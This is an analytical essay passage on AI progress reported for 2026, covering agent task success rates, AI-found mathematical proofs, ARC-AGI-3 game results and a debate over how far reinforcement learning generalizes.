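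OpenAI's figures suggest that task length isn't the main reason agents fail. If agents failed because steps went wrong at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, but the actual rate fell only to 35%. Something else must be stopping agents on many tasks, including short ones.

Poor judgment may be part of why models struggle with open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning, as discussed so far, starts from a given goal. Designing a useful test also requires working out which goal is worth pursuing, a choice that can't be checked against an answer key.

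### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematical research can take years, but a computer can check a finished proof written in a formal language. One example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite.

On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without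 an outside force.

If every agent ran the whole time, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work. Using many agents can help simply by producing more attempts. If each had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 would succeed is over 99%. This is pass@k on a very large scale, with a proof checker to pick out the success. Agents can also divide the work, with some proving intermediate results that others build on, but then the system has to plan the division. We can't determine from the number of agents and hours how much the extra attempts and the division of work each contributed. Blind guessing is not a plausible explanation, though, because a long proof, unlike a three-digit contest answer, is correct only if every step follows.

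Other results took far less computation. Quanta Magazine mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in one shot in May. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That estimate covers only the successes, and the list of solved problems omits any the model failed to solve.

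In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Within a day, it had retracted three and revised 14, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026). That is only about 2% of the papers, but mathematicians had little time to read them all.

To measure the overall effect, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On November 20, Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

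Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The data therefore don't support the idea that AI mainly supplies counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying a vast number of cases with little planning. The categories are rough, because a counterexample can also take a great deal of reasoning. For example, a flow that blows up is a counterexample to the idea that flows always stay smooth, and the hard part was proving that it blows up.

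### Games without instructions

Until recently, frontier systems seemed clearly weak at unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach the goal. The games use no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

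ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports very low first scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning. In one common failure, a model understood what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Models also abandoned correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

GPT-6 Astra, later the same year, nearly solved the whole set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested it with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model has to write down any notes it wants to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. These are some of the scores:

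| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Once the harness preserved the model's earlier work, the effort setting made almost no difference. This suggests that poor memory between moves can be mistaken for poor planning, and it supports the earlier doubt about the 8-puzzle experiment, in which GPT-5 could not see most of its previous moves.

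ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launching the games, and it expected an AI to need more actions than people even when it won. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so blind trial and error is unlikely to explain its results.

Astra's notes and programs show more clearly how it played. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were and what actions to take, in order. When it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through one maze game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Modelling the situation, choosing actions that lead to a goal and checking for surprises are most of what proactive planning requires.

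The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, because part of the set is public.

### Work that nobody can replay a thousand times

Computer use means operating ordinary programs and websites, for example to order something from a shop or file a tax return. It is usually easy to check whether the order went through. In June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why progress in computer use had nevertheless been much slower than in coding and mathematics. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Patel, 2026) gives some mundane reasons: models see much less high-quality visual data in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

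Patel's main explanation for the slow progress on computer use is that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. Developers can have a thousand agents attempt the same change on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Developers can build imitations of popular websites and programs, though in June this still took a lot of human labour. Patel expects that models will eventually build the imitations themselves and that computer use "may soon be solved". The essay gives no test scores, so the claim of slow progress is one observer's impression from the middle of the year.

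GRPO needs several attempts at the same problem, which fits Patel's argument. Long tasks also provide very little information per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model can learn from every token in pre-training, while reinforcement learning may take thousands or even millions of tokens to produce at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result provides only about 0.08 bits on average.

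Patel's harder cases are building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered. A person learns from a handful of such experiences, whereas current training needs an enormous number.

Patel also doubts that training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. The evidence for this is weak. It rests on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. Amodei was talking about how much text a model can use at once, not whether it can pursue a goal for a month, and Patel admits that this argument may read too much into the remark.

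Patel still sees a role for reinforcement learning in such work. In the essay's forecast for 2027, reinforcement learning makes an agent competent enough to start a real job, and the agent then learns from the job itself. One possible method is on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, developers would train the original model to match the predictions it makes when the whole session is in its context. This needs no verifier, but the model must have drawn the right lessons during the session.

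### The case for wider generalization

Patel says the laboratories are making the opposite bet, that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings should learn general habits, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The model might also not need to change its weights on the job, because if it could keep six months of work in its context, it could learn the job as a new employee does.

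In a September discussion with three researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical obstacle would most likely explain why superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, if it hadn't. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which models excel at everything people turn into a test or a training environment but still struggle in the real world. Millidge thought this was unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes in practice.

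John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, put more weight on bottlenecks. He said a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check its own work. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Patel had asked them to imagine that progress disappoints, so these answers aren't forecasts.

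Patel calls it an open empirical question how far reinforcement learning generalizes, and Millidge accepts that there may be a gap between training and reality. They disagree about how far skills learned on repeatable tasks will carry over to work that happens only once, with Millidge expecting more transfer. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support Millidge, since it worked out unfamiliar rules as it played. But those games can be restarted and scored by a program, so they resemble the tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. METR's results on judgment tasks support Patel. OpenAI's own figures partly support both, because the success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours doubled in seven months but was still below half.

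### What else changed

Reinforcement learning is only one possible cause of this progress. Developers have expanded it greatly since 2024, but newer systems also differ in size, in pre-training data and in how much worked reasoning they were trained on before reinforcement learning began. They also have better tools and longer memories, and developers can run many more copies at once.

On ARC-AGI-3, switching harness at maximum effort raised Astra's score by 36 points without further training. Someone who compared an old model in the Standard harness with a new one in the Provider Adapter could easily mistake better memory for better planning. The Navier–Stokes proof raises the same problem on a larger scale. A fair test of what reinforcement learning contributed would require giving Astra's base model the same tools, 88 hours and 10,000 copies of itself. The base model might fail completely,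 or it might find a proof more slowly, as some researchers would expect from the repeated-sampling studies.

A claim that something is impossible is easier to test, because one success refutes it whatever the cause. The clearest evidence of this kind is against LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate. At one uncorrectable error per 10,000 tokens, an agent's attempt of 500,000 tokens would be free of errors about once in 5 × 10²¹ tries, and even 10,000 parallel agents would almost certainly all fail. Agents now regularly finish tasks of that size, so they must make far fewer serious errors or recover from them. The problem LeCun called unfixable without a redesign no longer prevents long work, though he might reply that the companies have redesigned their models, since they don't publish all the details.

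A model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training text, because none existed, so the idea that language models only retrieve solutions has also become very hard to defend. A model may still build a new proof largely from familiar techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. An agent that learns the rules of a game by trying things out doesn't fit Newport's claim that these systems cannot explore.

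None of this affects the theorems about a single pass through the network, because these systems write out their work. Kambhampati's 2024 position also still holds in part, since a system of many agents whose proof must pass a proof checker resembles his group's LLM-Modulo design. His group didn't foresee how good the language model's proposals would become.
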